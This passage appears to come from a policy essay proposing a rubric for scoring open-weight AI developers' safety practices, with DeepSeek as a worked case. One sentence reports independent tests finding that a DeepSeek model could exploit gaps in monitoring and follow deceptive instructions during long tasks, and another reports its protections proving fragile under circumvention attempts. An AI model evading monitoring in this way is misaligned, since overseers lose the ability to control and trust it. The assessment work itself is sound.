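| Lasting safeguards | 2: a plausible argument that there is little to protect. 4: test results that support it | 2: a report on how well refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. 4: the developer's own tampering test shows that a safeguard lasts |
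| Release decision | 2: a short written reason. 4: also the risks considered and the name of the person who approved it | 2: a separate decision on the download, with a written reason. 4: also a threshold set before testing |

The other three parts depend more on how many people use the model. A small model on millions of phones needs signed files and a working security contact, since an attacker who replaced the download could harm all of its users. For a student's experiment with 50 downloads, a hash and an email address are enough.

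This lets the makers of a cassava model earn a 4 for testing after a few days' work. A frontier developer with a 3 may have done more testing, so the band should always appear beside the score, and rankings shouldn't mix bands.

### Averages and caps

Suppose two developers in the high band get these scores:

| Developer | Provenance | Testing | Lasting safeguards | Release decision | Flaw handling | Fixes |
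|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A signs its files and answers its email, but it barely tested the model and can't properly explain why it published the weights. B tested well and made a careful decision, then neglected the model after release. The ranking depends on how the assessor combines the scores:

| Rule | A | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
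| Simple average | 2.17 | 2.00 | A |
| Testing and release decision count double | 1.88 | 2.25 | B |
| Geometric mean | 1.82 | 1.82 | Tie |
| Total can't exceed 1 if testing or release decision is below 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | B |

A small change in the weights would erase A's lead under the simple average. If testing and the release decision each counted 1.25 times as much as each of the other parts, the two developers would tie, and any higher weight would put B ahead.

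The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a 2008 guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how an average lets one very high score make up for several very low ones. In its example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average, 6, as a country that scores 6 on all four measures. Their geometric means, found by multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root, are 2.14 and 6. But A's six scores and B's six scores both multiply to 36, so their geometric means are equal. A geometric mean also treats all six parts alike, and a 0 in any of them makes the total 0.

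The cap is the easiest of these rules to defend because good work elsewhere can't replace testing or a careful decision. A signature, for example, proves that a user has the file the developer meant to publish, but not that anyone checked what the model could do. Timing also matters, because B can improve its two worst scores next month by hiring someone to answer security reports, but A can no longer test its model before releasing it.

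One reasonable objection to the cap is that small differences in scores can have large effects. If A raised both of its low scores to 2, its total would jump from 1.00 to 2.50, so the result depends heavily on whether an assessor scores borderline evidence as a 1 or a 2. A smoother rule would cap the total at the lower of the two scores. The same improvement would then raise A's total only to 2.00, level with B. But that rule would also limit a developer that scored 2 in testing and 4 in everything else to a total of 2.00.

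A low score on lasting safeguards doesn't trigger the cap because hardly any developer of a highly capable model could show a safeguard that survives determined outsiders. If it did, nearly everyone would end up at 1 and readers would learn very little from the ranking. Weak safeguards can also be acceptable if tests show that the model has little dangerous ability without them. A developer has to make that argument as part of the release decision.

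A cap also hides information, so the assessor should publish A's result as "1.00, reduced from 2.17 because of testing and release decision". The OECD handbook recommends recalculating a ranking under other reasonable rules to see whether the order changes. Here A and B change places, and readers should know that their order depends on a judgement about which parts matter most.

### When the evidence is missing

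Developer C scores 3 for provenance, 3 for testing, 2 for the release decision and 2 for fixes. The assessor couldn't find out enough to score lasting safeguards or flaw handling. The four known scores add up to 10, and the two unknown ones could add anything from 0 to 8.

| Treatment of the unknown scores | C's result |
|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 |
| Leave them out | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.50 |
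| Report the range | 10 ÷ 6 to 18 ÷ 6, or 1.67 to 3.00 |

Leaving out the unknown scores is the worst option, because it gives C the same result as if both were 2.5. A developer could then gain by hiding bad evidence, as with OpenSSF's Scorecard.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University publishes with researchers elsewhere, effectively gives no points for silence. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and gave a point only when a company disclosed enough, so partial disclosure could earn nothing. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statements that it used web pages, e-books and licensed data, but gives it 0 for disclosure of how it acquired its data.

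That rule suits a transparency index, since a company that says nothing has disclosed nothing. It also gives companies a clear way to improve. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Publishing the weights made less difference than one might expect. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

A score for safety practice measures more than disclosure, so a developer's silence is harder to interpret. DIGITIMES reporters Chang and Hsiao describe a press report that DeepSeek had quietly assessed the public dangers of its models and published nothing (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). If the report is right, scoring DeepSeek zero for testing would have been wrong. Such cases may become more common, since Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report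 on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly call for private disclosure.

When an assessor finds no evidence of a practice, they have to ask whether it could exist without outsiders seeing it. A signature, a security contact or a change note is useless if nobody can find it, so a thorough search that finds none justifies a low score. Private tests and committee meetings can happen without leaving a public trace, so the assessor should record them as "unknown".

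Before writing "unknown", the assessor should send the developer a list of what is missing and allow a few weeks for a reply. A more thorough search also helps. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents noticeably improved their search for company information, although people still had to review every item. Companies that prepared their own reports for Wan and colleagues' index scored considerably higher than those for which the team gathered the evidence. The team takes this as a sign that the scores partly measure how much effort companies put in.

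Reporting a range is more honest than counting unknown scores as zero, but it doesn't show where in the range the true score probably lies. C would beat B's 2.00 if its two unknown scores added up to 3 or more, as they do in 19 of the 25 possible combinations. Those combinations aren't equally likely, though, because companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. The OECD handbook warns that no statistical test can show whether data are missing for a reason connected to their value, so filling the gaps with an industry average would be a guess.

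The best compromise is to rank developers by the low end of their ranges and publish each full range beside the rank. C would then rank below B, with "1.67 to 3.00, two parts unknown" next to its name. This gives C a strong reason to supply the missing evidence and shows readers that C may well be better than its rank suggests.

The cap also applies when the score for testing or the release decision is unknown. If C's unknown scores had been in those two parts and its other scores still added up to 10, the low end would drop from 1.67 to 1.00.

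EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for DeepSeek V3.2 shows why these rules have to exist before scoring starts. The model got about 55 out of 100 for human rights and 96 for resisting political and social harms, but the third part has no score. The certificate gives the total as "NaN / 100" (NaN means "not a number"), with a grade of D and the rating "Poor". If the three parts count equally, the total could be anywhere from 51 to 84, so the numbers don't support that rating.

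### DeepSeek before and after its policy

DeepSeek is a good test of the sheet because it published a detailed policy on 3 December 2026 without releasing new weights under it. The provisional scores below are based on V4 Pro, the flagship DeepSeek released in August, and the last column assumes the company's next open-weight release follows the policy.

| Part | Before the policy | Policy in force, no new release | First release that follows it |
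|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lasting safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release decision | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Flaw handling | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fixes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Average | 0.50 to 1.83 | 0.67 to 2.00 | 1.00 to 2.33 |
| Total after the cap | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 2.33 |

V4 Pro probably belongs in the middle band. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reports that Concordia found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas tested. Given that finding, DeepSeek's own rules would have put the model in the lowest tier, and it wouldn't have needed the committee's approval.

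For provenance, DeepSeek has published a general account of how it trains its models, but it describes the data in categories too broad for an outsider to trace. Published hashes or a valid signature could raise its provenance score, and an assessor can check for both in minutes.

Testing gets a 1 because DeepSeek paid for Concordia's evaluation and let Concordia report freely, but the results came out more than three months after the weights. DeepSeek could raise this score by publishing dated results from any private tests done before the release.

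Lasting safeguards also get a 1. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that V4 Pro is safer than the previous version, but that Concordia found its protections fragile when testers tried to get around them. Results from independent tests of DeepSeek's latest model in October were also mixed. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

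The rows for flaw handling and fixes stay unknown because the Wiz case concerned only DeepSeek's own servers. To fill them in, an assessor would have to send test reports and review the company's past releases.

The policy raises one score, the release decision, from 0 to 1, because DeepSeek has now said what it will test and who has to approve a release. If DeepSeek doesn't restore or confirm the missing document, the middle column should be the same as the first.

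The policy can't change the scores for testing or lasting safeguards, because V4 Pro's weights haven't changed. The exposure line also stays the same for that reason, and the top of the range after the cap stays at 1.00.

DeepSeek's next model card will therefore matter more than the policy. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company's evaluations will cover what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether the mitigations work, so an assessor can look for all three. If the card only confirms that the tests took place, the testing score would stay at 1. Scores and methods for the bare weights would raise it to 2, and combining them with a written reason for the release would lift the cap. To earn a higher mark for lasting safeguards, DeepSeek would need to report results from fine-tuned copies, and a 4 would require a tampering test. The policy doesn't clearly promise either.

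### How developers could game the sheet

Because the cap stops applying at 2, many developers will aim for exactly 2 in testing and the release decision. Something like this may already happen with the transparency index. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that it scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. The evidence required for a 2 therefore has to describe practice that would be acceptable if every developer stopped there.

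A developer could also test its model half-heartedly so that it looks weak and lands in a lower band. Open weights make this risky, since anyone can rerun the tests. Assessors should repeat the tests for at least a few models each year, without announcing which.

A developer can also raise its score by submitting its best-documented release and leaving out a more popular one, so the assessor should choose which releases to assess. The assessor should publish the criteria so that developers know what good practice is, but keep the timing and content of the test reports secret. Otherwise, the security team will answer those reports promptly and ignore the rest.

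### Disagreement and conflicts of interest

Two people should score each developer separately and compare results only when both have finished. If they differ by one point on provenance, the average moves by 0.17. A disagreement over whether to give testing a 1 or a 2 can move the total by more than a whole point, so a third person should settle it, and the assessors should note the disagreement in the published result. If assessors often differ by two points on the same part, the wording of the sheet is probably the cause.

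Some serious concerns won't fit any of the six parts. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first while its reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". The sheet should have room for a short comment on such concerns, but the comment should not affect the total.

Few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and many of them work or have worked for developers. Wan and colleagues handled one such case well when Kevin Klyman, a co-author, began a job at Google in October 2025. They state that the team had finished all the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

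Concordia AI has a harder problem, because the terms it agreed with DeepSeek protect only that one evaluation. Concordia also wrote a framework with Z.ai, one of DeepSeek's competitors, and helped write the one that supplied DeepSeek's red lines. None of this suggests that its test results are wrong, but somebody else should score the two companies' policies, because Concordia would partly be judging its own ideas.

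### When to score again

A practice score should last a year at most. The assessor should revise it sooner if the developer releases a major model, changes its policy or mishandles a serious flaw. A company's practice can also get worse. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The assessor should check exposure more often, perhaps every four months. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate it would grow more than eightfold in a year, so a reference model from January may look weak by December. The assessor should choose a new reference model each year but keep reporting the distance from the old one, because otherwise the reports won't show gradual increases in risk.

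Changes to the sheet can look like changes in the companies. Mistral lost 37 points in the 2025 transparency index, and the average also dropped sharply, but Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies. Some of the fall may reflect harder questions. An assessor who changes the sheet should rescore the previous year's evidence under the new version and publish both results.

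For DeepSeek, the next assessment should take place when it publishes its next open-weight model, even if that is only a few weeks away.
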